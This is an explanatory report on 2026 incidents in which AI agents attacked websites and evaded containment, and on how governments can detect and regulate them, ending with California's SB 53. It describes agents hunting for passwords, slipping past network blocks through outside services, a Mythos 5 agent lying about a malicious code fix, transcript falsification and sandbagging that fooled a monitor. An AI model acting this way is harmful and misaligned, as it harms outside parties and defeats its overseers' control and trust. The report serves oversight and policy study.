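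On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrator passwords and for the benchmark's private evaluation logs. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, which gives the fullest account of what followed, Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. Within three hours it received 487 messages, some from agents posing as Epoch AI employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy it had set up. Trajectory Labs discovered the behaviour separately by rereading its transcripts and told Epoch AI the next morning.

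The two organisations moved the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy, found the network address of the real site and connected to it directly. Trajectory Labs blocked the addresses they had used, but an agent found another. When Trajectory Labs blocked all direct connections, an agent retrieved the site's public pages through an outside service that reads web pages for its users. The agents had also turned a shared store of software packages into a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had done with a package server.

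Epoch AI agreed to further tests from 26 October, knowing the agents would have internet access. The agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy. Trajectory Labs suspended all its tests on 2 November and has admitted faults in its procedures, including running experiments without consent.

Punto Informatico concludes that the model's protections against this kind of behaviour do not work, but one test cannot show that in general, because Trajectory Labs deliberately combined an impossible goal with constant pressure to continue. The case does show that an incident can come to light much faster when both sides are watching. The evaluator and the site's owner had shared what they knew within about a day, whereas the companies that Gemini entered waited two months or more. Trajectory Labs could have avoided the first event by asking Epoch AI for permission and testing on a copy from the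 start, though the agents' later escapes show that it would also have had to disconnect the copy from the internet.

### Working out whose agent it was

Attribution means establishing which model, run and company an action came from. A website's server log normally records the time of each request, the IP address it came from, what was requested and the name the visiting program sent. These records usually let the owner show what happened to the site and whether a program did it. The owner can also compare the IP addresses with the public registry of address blocks, and with lists such as the one OpenAI publishes for ChatGPT's page-fetching tool.

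A website's log is less useful when an agent reaches the site through an intermediary. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the non-profit Transluce, examines a security service that opens any web address a user submits and publishes a record of the visit. Agents with restricted internet access had been using it to open pages for them. The target's log would show the service's address, but the service's records contained the full requests, including attempts to hack three providers of public data in May and June.

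Cable and colleagues linked two of these attempts to the DseWiki agents because the targets, tactics and timing matched. This type of activity on the security service had also collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. They did not directly link the third attempt, against the University of New Mexico, to the agents. One of the two linked attempts targeted an Australian government health site. On the day they published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement. The attempt on the health site was probably part of the activity he announced, which suggests that the researchers' method can work.

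Researchers had less evidence in other cases. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that Transluce could not confidently link attempts against Canada's national archives to OpenAI, although they resembled earlier activity by OpenAI's agents. A US Department of Education website received more than 200,000 requests, and the data that the agents were looking for seemed to match a question in DeepSearchQA, a benchmark made by Google. Antena 3's *Agenți AI scăpați de sub control au încercat să spargă site-uri guvernamentale* says that the evidence suggests that Google's and OpenAI's agents were behind the two cases. A match with a benchmark identifies the task but is weak evidence of whose agents were involved, because developers also test their models on rivals' benchmarks.

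Somebody who wanted to blame OpenAI could rent computers on Azure and give a few hundred agents names that point to OpenAI. A stranger could also run an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, and the model's developer would have no record of the run and could truthfully say that it had found nothing. Asking the agent does not help much, because models sometimes name the wrong company as their maker, and the agents in these cases impersonated real people. The dates in the DseWiki agents' names were also unreliable, because each agent had apparently been told a random date.

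Only the organisation that ran an agent can say what its instructions were and check its logs to see how many other agents behaved the same way. When a customer or an evaluator runs the agent, the model's developer may be able to confirm which model it was. Epoch AI, for example, could describe the agents' conduct in detail, but it relied on Trajectory Labs to identify the model as Gemini 4 Argon and did not verify this. OpenAI's confirmation in September established who had run the DseWiki agents, but not whether they were in training or under evaluation.

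A site owner who suspects that a visitor is an AI agent should save the logs before the server overwrites them, and copy suspicious pages before deleting them. A report to the developer should include exact times and several complete requests, so that staff can search their transcripts for matches. It should state separately what happened to the site, why the visitor seems to be an AI agent, which model it may be and who may have run it, because the owner may be certain what happened but only guessing who ran the agent.

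### Why outsiders' counts are not a rate

Outsiders find incidents that leave public traces. The Nightingale researchers could reconstruct the DseWiki messages because the wiki had kept its history. Cable and colleagues had only the security service's public records, and they say that successful attacks may be hidden in its private records. Even a well-documented attack may be only partly visible. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes two public repositories where the agents that attacked Hugging Face stored files. The uploads cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours.

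The number of known cases also depends on where and how hard people look. Within days of the DseWiki report, The Indian Express put the number of websites involved at 10 or more, Fortune (2026) reported 12 more, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding others. The count rose because volunteers had learned what to search for, not because the agents had become more active. OpenAI's agents often included the company's name in their own names and worked mostly from one cloud service, and these clues make them easier to find than other agents. Agents that used ordinary names and another company's computers could have behaved just as badly without anyone noticing.

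Owners of large websites have better records and more staff to read them than owners of small ones, who might never look at theirs. *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia* (Januschewsky, 2026) says that the Wikimedia Foundation, which operates Wikipedia, reported on 5 October that agents it attributes to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and sent its servers millions of requests.

Public databases also introduce errors. The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI to write its summaries, has at least three entries for DseWiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts their start in May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges them with the attack on Hugging Face. The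 AI Incident Database lists the incident once, with the correct date. Counting the OECD's entries by year would therefore show a false trend.

The developers' own reviews suggest that outsiders have seen only a small part of the incidents. The blogger thezvi, in *What Also Happened*, quotes a later OpenAI notice saying the company had informed "dozens of third parties", and cites a report that OpenAI and Anthropic were together examining tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may turn out to be trivial, so the total cannot be compared directly with the number outsiders have found. Calculating how often incidents occur also requires the number of runs in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic had both numbers for its own tests, but only OpenAI can know how many of its agents received the same research task and never wrote to a wiki.

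## How a government can find out for itself

Website owners and volunteers find incidents through the traces that agents leave. A government has more options, because it can negotiate access to the models, pass laws and protect whistleblowers inside companies. It also runs websites that agents visited uninvited in 2026.

| Method | Power or consent needed | In use by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models | The developer's consent in Britain and the US, and nobody's if the weights are public. The EU can compel access. | Yes |
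| Summaries of internal-use risk | A statute | Yes, in California |
| Outside audits | The developer's consent, or a statute | Single reviews by consent. Illinois requires annual audits from 2028. |
| Evaluators inside the company | The developer's consent | Anthropic and OpenAI have promised it. |
| Employee channels | A statute that protects those who use them | Yes, in the EU and California |
| Alerts from affected organisations | None if the alert is voluntary | Yes, though not designed for AI agents |
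| Canaries on government sites | None | No government is publicly known to use them against AI agents. |
| Cloud providers' records | A statute, or a court order in a single case | Proposed in the US |

### The British tests of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models that developers give it access to under voluntary agreements. On 25 July 2026, it was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to break in and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran seven models on them in a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had live internet access so they could download tools, and that AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' maximum capabilities.

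In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. AISI gives the number of runs for two of the models. The figure for the other five models and the count of nine affected Mythos 5 runs were calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
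| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's long effort to get malicious code into a public software project. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent mistook two unconnected developers for targets because of coincidental matches in keywords and domain records. One of its fake accounts posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code. When another user called the code malicious, the agent claimed that it had fixed a mistake, but it had put in a new malicious version.

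In a separate run, a Mythos 5 agent left its GitHub login details in public for other agents to use. GPT-5.6 Sol picked up a token that a rival developer's agent had left behind, according to OpenAI (2026). Sol also exposed a server carrying attack code to the internet, but the set-up did not work.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, although it says several cases came close. Cautious people stopped the worst attempts. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who distrusted it opened it only on an isolated system.

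The institute learned of this on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. AISI stopped every run within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had started on 25 July, and it had no monitor for watching the evaluation in real time. It told OpenAI on 3 August and the public a day later. By then or soon after, it had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar cases. A government that tests dangerous models can cause an incident as well as discover one, so it needs the same logs, monitors and notification procedures as a developer.

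AISI had some warning, because on 21 July it had reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating here means taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol as 12.6%. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

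### Why 10 in 122 is not a failure rate

Ten runs in 122 is 8.2%, but this figure does not show how often a product built on these models would attack strangers. AISI tested the models without classifiers, a form the public cannot buy. The agents also spent long periods on hard hacking exercises, which most customers do not ask for. In some runs a faulty prompt made it appear that the agent could succeed only by leaving the intended scope, and no instruction restricted what it could do on the internet.

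The total also depends on the mix of models, because unsanctioned actions occurred in 21% of the Mythos 5 runs, 3% of the GPT-5.6 Sol runs and none of the others. The runs were not fully independent either, because some agents reused what others had left behind.

Even for a single model, the rate depends on where the test begins. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of the replays. Three other models did so in 0 to 13% of theirs.

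AISI ran its own replays, in which it edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on and repeatedly told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the rate of attacks did not fall, and the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful before carrying on. This result is stronger than Anthropic's finding from its own earlier incidents, where Mythos 5 stopped once the evidence was unambiguous. A government with access to a model can check a developer's explanation in this way, which it could not do from a written incident report.

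AISI's next published test, run entirely in simulation, checked GPT-6 Astra before release for the same kind of attack on software projects, again without classifiers. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to list exactly what was in scope, Astra still completed attacks, but only occasionally.

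These percentages, which also aren't failure rates for the public product, rank the two newest models in the opposite order from OpenAI's launch announcement. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI as saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both results can be correct because the tests were different. Socket, which sells software security, complains that the announcement left out the independent findings, although OpenAI's longer safety document did describe them.

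### How many runs it takes to see a rare event

If a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of runs and the runs are independent, the chance that it doesn't misbehave in any of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

At the July rate of 8.2%, a test of 30 runs would have about an 8% chance of producing no affected runs (0.918³⁰ ≈ 0.077). GPT-5.6 Sol alone had one affected run in 35, and at that rate the chance would be about 42%. If the true rate were one in 23,501, as in Anthropic's first review of its own tests, the chance would be 99.9%.

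A clean result still sets a limit on how common the behaviour can be. The limit is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)ⁿ equals 0.05. When *p* is small, this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound, because if the true rate were any higher, a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring.

| Runs with no event | 95% upper bound on the rate |
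|---|---|
| 30 | about one in 10 |
| 122 | about one in 41 |
| 1,000 | about one in 333 |
| 70,503 | about one in 23,501 |

The bound also shows that the July tests established little about the five models that did nothing wrong. Those models had about nine runs each, 44 in total, and a model that misbehaves in nearly 30% of runs could still have nine clean ones.

An institute is unlikely to do 70,000 runs for each model. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on a newer exercise was $168 per successful run. At that price, 70,503 runs would cost about $11.8 million for one model and one exercise.

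Showing that a model can do something takes far fewer runs, because one success is enough. The newer exercise, Zero Energy, is a well-defended simulated network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that reached the end, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model with a true success rate below 78% would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. This time AISI kept the internet off, but a set-up error started both Astra models further inside the network than intended, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would get in from outside.

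The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the same government, used the result to publicly urge organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test did not show whether a model could evade a capable security team.

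In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American testing centre within NIST, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, which worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other sites. OpenAI had voluntarily given CAISI early access.

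Testers can make a rare behaviour more likely by setting a task with no permitted solution, or by restarting a model at the moment when an earlier one went wrong, as Anthropic did when it got 83%. These tests show what a model will do under pressure, but not how often it does so in ordinary use. To measure that, a government would need the developer's own records of millions of runs.

### Models that recognise a test

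The arithmetic depends on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere. AISI named "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of its Astra result, because the model may have acted differently after spotting signs that its surroundings were artificial. Such signs are hard to remove. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of the human operators, despite the countermeasures in place at the start.

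A model's suspicion that it is being tested could make the result too reassuring or too alarming. The model may be more careful than usual, or it may attack more freely because it believes its victims are fictional. But a model can be wrong to believe that everything is staged, as Mythos 5 was, and could then cause real harm. Harmful behaviour is therefore not always safe to discount just because the model recognised the simulation.

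A model could also hide an ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI told models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides abilities unasked. But a government can't conclude from a low score alone that a model lacks an ability. OpenAI also cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

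Government testers also see only what the developer gives them access to. AISI had little time with Astra before its release and could not finish testing how well monitors would work when the model acted as an agent. The institute had planned to rely on summaries of Astra's reasoning for monitoring, but in long simulated hacking runs, up to 80% of those summaries were missing from what it received.

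A government doesn't need permission to test a model whose weights are public. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed one such model, Kimi K3 from China's Moonshot AI, in 2026. But they could learn only about the model's abilities, not about any incident on Moonshot's own computers.

### Summaries of internal use

To cover the stage before release, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Developers submit the summaries through a confidential portal.

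These summaries could reveal that a company has begun using a much more capable model internally, and what it thinks might go wrong. An official who reads several companies' summaries could also notice that one company has assessed a danger the others have ignored. However, the duty covers risk assessments, so a company could comply without listing its past incidents. The company also carries out the assessment and decides what to put in the summary.

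Quarterly summaries may also come too late. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face about six and a half weeks after they first reached the internet, and there could easily have been no summary in that time. If there had been one, it would have been useful only if its writers had known about the agents' message board and understood its importance. The summaries are confidential, so the public cannot judge how informative they have been.

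### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

An outside auditor can check a developer's claims against its records. So far, such audits have depended on the developer's consent and covered single events, as when METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the US government is also considering audits. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, said in October 2026 that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk. Under this arrangement, the government would learn of a problem only if the board reported it or officials checked compliance themselves.

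Auditors will find more incidents by checking the process that is supposed to catch them than by reading a random sample of transcripts, which will probably miss rare ones. They can confirm that logs are complete, monitors are running and somebody acted on past alerts. AISI already does part of this in exercises where its staff, with AI companies' consent, try to get past the companies' internal monitors.

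Annual audits are suited to finding faults that last a long time. Anthropic's logging failure on its contractor platforms lasted almost a year, so a yearly audit would probably have taken place during it. A yearly audit might also have uncovered OpenAI's decision in June to let the ExploitGym run continue, but quite possibly not until months after the attack.

An evaluator working inside the company could have questioned that decision on the day it was made. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers embed outside evaluators, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever other developers did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment. These evaluators could see training runs, internal discussions and near misses that never reach a formal report.

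Evaluators who work inside a company rely on its staff to know what to look at, and a few people cannot follow hundreds of millions of transcripts. They may also come to share the company's view of what is normal. For a government, the most important term is whether evaluators may contact it without asking the company first. Evaluators under contract usually report to their client. In July, one of OpenAI's models broke into a real website during a test by Irregular. Irregular notified OpenAI, which told the public six days later.

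### Employees who come forward

Employees can tell an authority about things that no test or audit would reveal, such as a manager's decision to ignore a warning. They may also know about an incident before the company has classified it.

The EU AI Office has a secure inbox for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, including contractors. They can stay anonymous while they follow the progress of their report and answer questions, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*. The office has two other channels, neither of which is anonymous. One is a general complaints tool, which does not cover the duties specific to general-purpose models. The other is for companies that build products on somebody else's model.

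California's SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain serious concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The public can submit confidential incident reports through the same portal that receives developers' summaries.

The publicly known incidents of 2026 came to light through security alerts, searches of old transcripts, outside researchers or the press, not through any of these official channels. However, a confidential tip may have started an official inquiry that nobody has announced.

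Most of what employees knew has come out in other ways. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that tests had to move as fast as possible to keep releases on time, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The employees said that no extra security measures followed. The reporters saw the messages, and their article appeared on 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack began. An official who had received those emails in the spring would have had a reason to ask how OpenAI contained its tests.

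David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and publicly criticised the company's safety culture, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. In November, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic staff were worried about the power of unreleased models, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. A form that asks for the date and effects of an incident would not suit these warnings, which were about risk and management.

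Fear of dismissal is a likely reason for silence. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes a congressman who called them whistleblowers and a company spokesperson who said they had mishandled sensitive information. Nobody has published what they shared, so we don't know whether it concerned an incident. SB 53 does not name outside organisations among its official recipients, and anyone considering a disclosure would want to check the list first. Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals show the danger of relying on companies to regulate themselves. He helps AI whistleblowers, so he has both experience of the subject and a stake in it.

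### Alerts and canaries

Organisations that AI agents break into can report the intrusions to a national cyber agency, which can compare the reports. If five companies report similar intrusions in one week, the agency may recognise a single campaign that each company took for a local problem. In Britain, AISI encourages organisations to join the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which tells members about possible attacks on their networks. Ordinary cybersecurity services like this can pass on evidence of agents before anyone proves that AI was involved.

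Victims cannot report intrusions they have not noticed, and governments have missed intrusions too. Australia learned only from OpenAI that one of the company's agents had got into the Medicare statistics portal and reached non-public files. Incidents that stay within a developer's network produce no such reports from victims.

A government can place canaries on its own sites without asking anyone. It might add a page to a visa website that is hidden from human visitors and marked for search engines to skip, or leave a false password for a nonexistent database in public code. In July, OpenAI's agents collected working credentials from a public dataset, so they might well have tried such a password. Criminals also search for leaked passwords and would probably set off most of the alarms. The canary would record the exact time and the full request, which officials could send to developers to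 compare with their transcripts.

Canaries would have been less useful against the form submissions of 2025 and 2026. The agent that sent Philadelphia police a false tip used a public form in the ordinary way and touched nothing that a legitimate visitor would have avoided. Officials can look for that behaviour only in the submissions themselves, for example several applications that come from the same cloud service and contain invented details.

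### What cloud providers already know

Many developers rent computers from cloud companies, and a government could use those companies' records as a warning of a new capability before any test. *Governing Through the Cloud* argues that providers can mostly tell, from information they already hold, whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing power the work has used. Providers already measure each customer's use for billing, as *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* points out, and they can cut a customer off at any stage.

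*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that the US require compute providers to verify who their customers are, as banks do, and suggested that this could help identify sudden advances in capability and warn those affected. The Biden administration planned similar rules. Lawfare expected them to show the government who was training advanced systems on American clouds, but also to raise objections abroad about privacy and the reach of US law. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the AI part of the plan.

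A very large training run suggests that a more capable model is coming, but doesn't show what the model will be able to do. The records reveal even less about control incidents. To a cloud provider, OpenAI's July evaluation would have looked like a customer running many agents, which is normal. A scheme limited to cloud companies would also not cover a developer that owns its data centres.

Cloud records may be more useful after an incident, for finding out whose agents were involved. The researchers who studied DseWiki traced the agents' edits to Microsoft Azure but could not identify the customer, though Microsoft presumably could have. An authority might have identified the customer in June, while the wiki's moderator was still deleting the pages by hand, if it had a court order or a law that gave it quick access to records for specific addresses and times.

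## What developers must report in the United States

No federal law requires an AI developer to tell the government that its agent has broken into someone else's computers. Three states have passed reporting laws. California's has applied since January 2026, and New York's and Illinois's take effect at the start of 2027. All three require developers to report a "critical safety incident", and California officials decided that the break-in at Hugging Face was not one.

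California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is better known by its bill number, SB 53. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains the approach behind it. The state trusts developers to design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check, including incident reports.

### Which developers and models California's law covers

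Under California's SB 53, the duty to report depends first on how much computation a developer uses to train a model. The statute, which the legal database AGORA reproduces in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. The count includes any later training that modifies the model. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to, so the reporting duty can apply before the model is finished.

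A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but only large ones must send summaries to the state about the risks from using their models internally.

The incident must also involve a frontier model. For smaller models, the law only encourages reports. Outsiders often can't tell whether a model counts as a frontier model, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they used to train it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, may well not count as one.

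The law does not exempt models that the developer has not released, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. The law therefore covers events in training and testing if they meet its definition of an incident.

### The four critical safety incidents

The statute lists four kinds:

1. Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, results in death or bodily injury.
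2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This has to happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

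A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

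The clauses on theft of weights and loss of control apply only if someone is injured, and one injured person is enough. Suppose an agent escapes from a test, gets into a hospital's network and switches off an infusion pump. The developer must report this if a patient is hurt, but the loss-of-control clause doesn't apply if a nurse notices in time, even though the agent did the same thing. Theft of weights likewise isn't reportable until someone has used them to injure a person, which could be months later.

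Late amendments to SB 53 added the condition of death or injury to the clauses on weights and loss of control, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary of the bill. The bill's whistleblower protections are broader. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, an incident involving weights also counts if it leads to property damage or loss, and the model need not be a frontier model. An employee could therefore disclose a "critical safety incident" that the employer has no duty to report.

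The deception clause is the only one that doesn't require harm. It has its own limits:

- The model must deceive its developer. An agent that lies to the police or to a stranger on GitHub does not qualify on that ground.
- It must use deception. Getting out through an unlocked door may defeat a control without deceiving anybody.
- A test designed to provoke this kind of deception doesn't count, which lets researchers study it without filing a report each time.
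- The event must show that a catastrophe has become materially more likely.

The statute does not define "deceptive techniques" or "loss of control", and it gives no baseline for measuring an increase in risk. A developer that had already rated its model as very dangerous could therefore argue that an incident showed no increase.

### Deadlines, contents and penalties

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

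Both periods start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a strange log entry does not yet count as one. A company whose staff are still debating whether a model deceived them could claim that it has discovered nothing reportable. The 24-hour rule has a further gap because it applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and most of that definition requires harm that has happened. If an agent is about to hurt someone for the first time, SB 53 does not require a warning unless the agent has also deceived its developer in the way the law describes.

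Under the section on reporting, which Counsel Stack reproduces, the report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer may send an amended report if it learns more, but doesn't have to. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) object that such a report would leave out most of what officials need to know. The developer would not have to disclose how it built the sandbox, what instructions the agents had, how long detection took, or whether earlier events had given a warning.

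Cal OES must review the reports that developers submit and may review those from the public. Cal OES or the attorney general may then pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain the reports under the state's public records law. From 1 January 2027 Cal OES must publish an annual summary, with the companies' names removed.

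According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own published safety framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The section sets no penalty for frontier developers below the revenue threshold, though they have the same duty to report.

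### Applying the law to Hugging Face

No one was injured in the July attack, and no known loss came near a billion dollars, so only the definition's deception clause might apply.

Arnold and Llerena examined the clause in July, when little was public. They thought its conditions on deception and on the type of evaluation were arguably met, though nobody outside OpenAI knew then whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The requirement of increased catastrophic risk seemed the hardest to satisfy, because the attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion-dollar loss. The reports of 26 August supplied much of the missing information.

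| Condition | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | Agents falsified recorded results in at least 96 transcripts and looked for ways to make false solutions appear genuine. | The known falsifications were small trials, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors read. |
| Aim of subverting controls or monitoring | Agents wanted to get past a scorer that they expected to check their transcripts. | OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and a scorer may not count as a control. |
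| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit this | ExploitGym measures hacking and was not built to provoke deception of OpenAI. | OpenAI had removed safeguards to see the models' full hacking ability. |
| Materially increased catastrophic risk | Hundreds of agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control. The definition of catastrophic risk mentions both. | The attack injured nobody, and the agents were trying to pass a test. |

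The case for deception is considerably stronger after August than it was in July. The clause concerns what the model was trying to subvert, so it matters little that the scorer's check did not exist. Lawyers could still reasonably disagree about whether the condition on catastrophic risk is met. One could say that agents able to take over another company's servers in under 13 hours could do far worse to a hospital or a power grid. Another could answer that the attack showed an ability OpenAI was already measuring, and that possible harm to other targets is speculation.

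Arnold and Llerena also object to the design of the clause. It requires a report only when a model has deceived its developer and the event points to a greater danger, but often only an investigation can establish these facts, and the report might be what starts that investigation.

If the clause did apply and OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 4 August. OpenAI had already told the public about the incident by then, so the state would have learned little new from the report unless officials had used it to ask for more information.

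### What California officials decided

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The remark does not show which condition the attack failed to meet, and Snow made it 16 days before OpenAI and the outside researchers published their reports. Cal OES kept to its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

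The statute excludes evaluations only in its deception clause, and only those designed to elicit the deception. If an agent escaped from any test and injured someone, the developer would have to report it. Mission Local's summary, which describes the law as covering certain incidents that happen "outside of an evaluation", makes the exclusion sound broader than it is.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, considers it a compromise. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, thinks SB 1047 would at least have started work on mandatory audits and duties to prevent loss of control. Newsom's office replied that he had signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

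At the hearing Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds when the legislature passed it. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying. A lack of reports would not show whether developers were complying, because the bar for reporting is so high that a compliant developer might have nothing to report.

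OpenAI also wants SB 53 changed to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It probably wouldn't cover the visa applications, since Anthropic's model filled in a public form and isn't known to have taken confidential information. A monitoring requirement also wouldn't by itself oblige anyone to report what is found through monitoring.

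### The attorney general's lawsuit

The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued the company on 16 November. The lawsuit was the first by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

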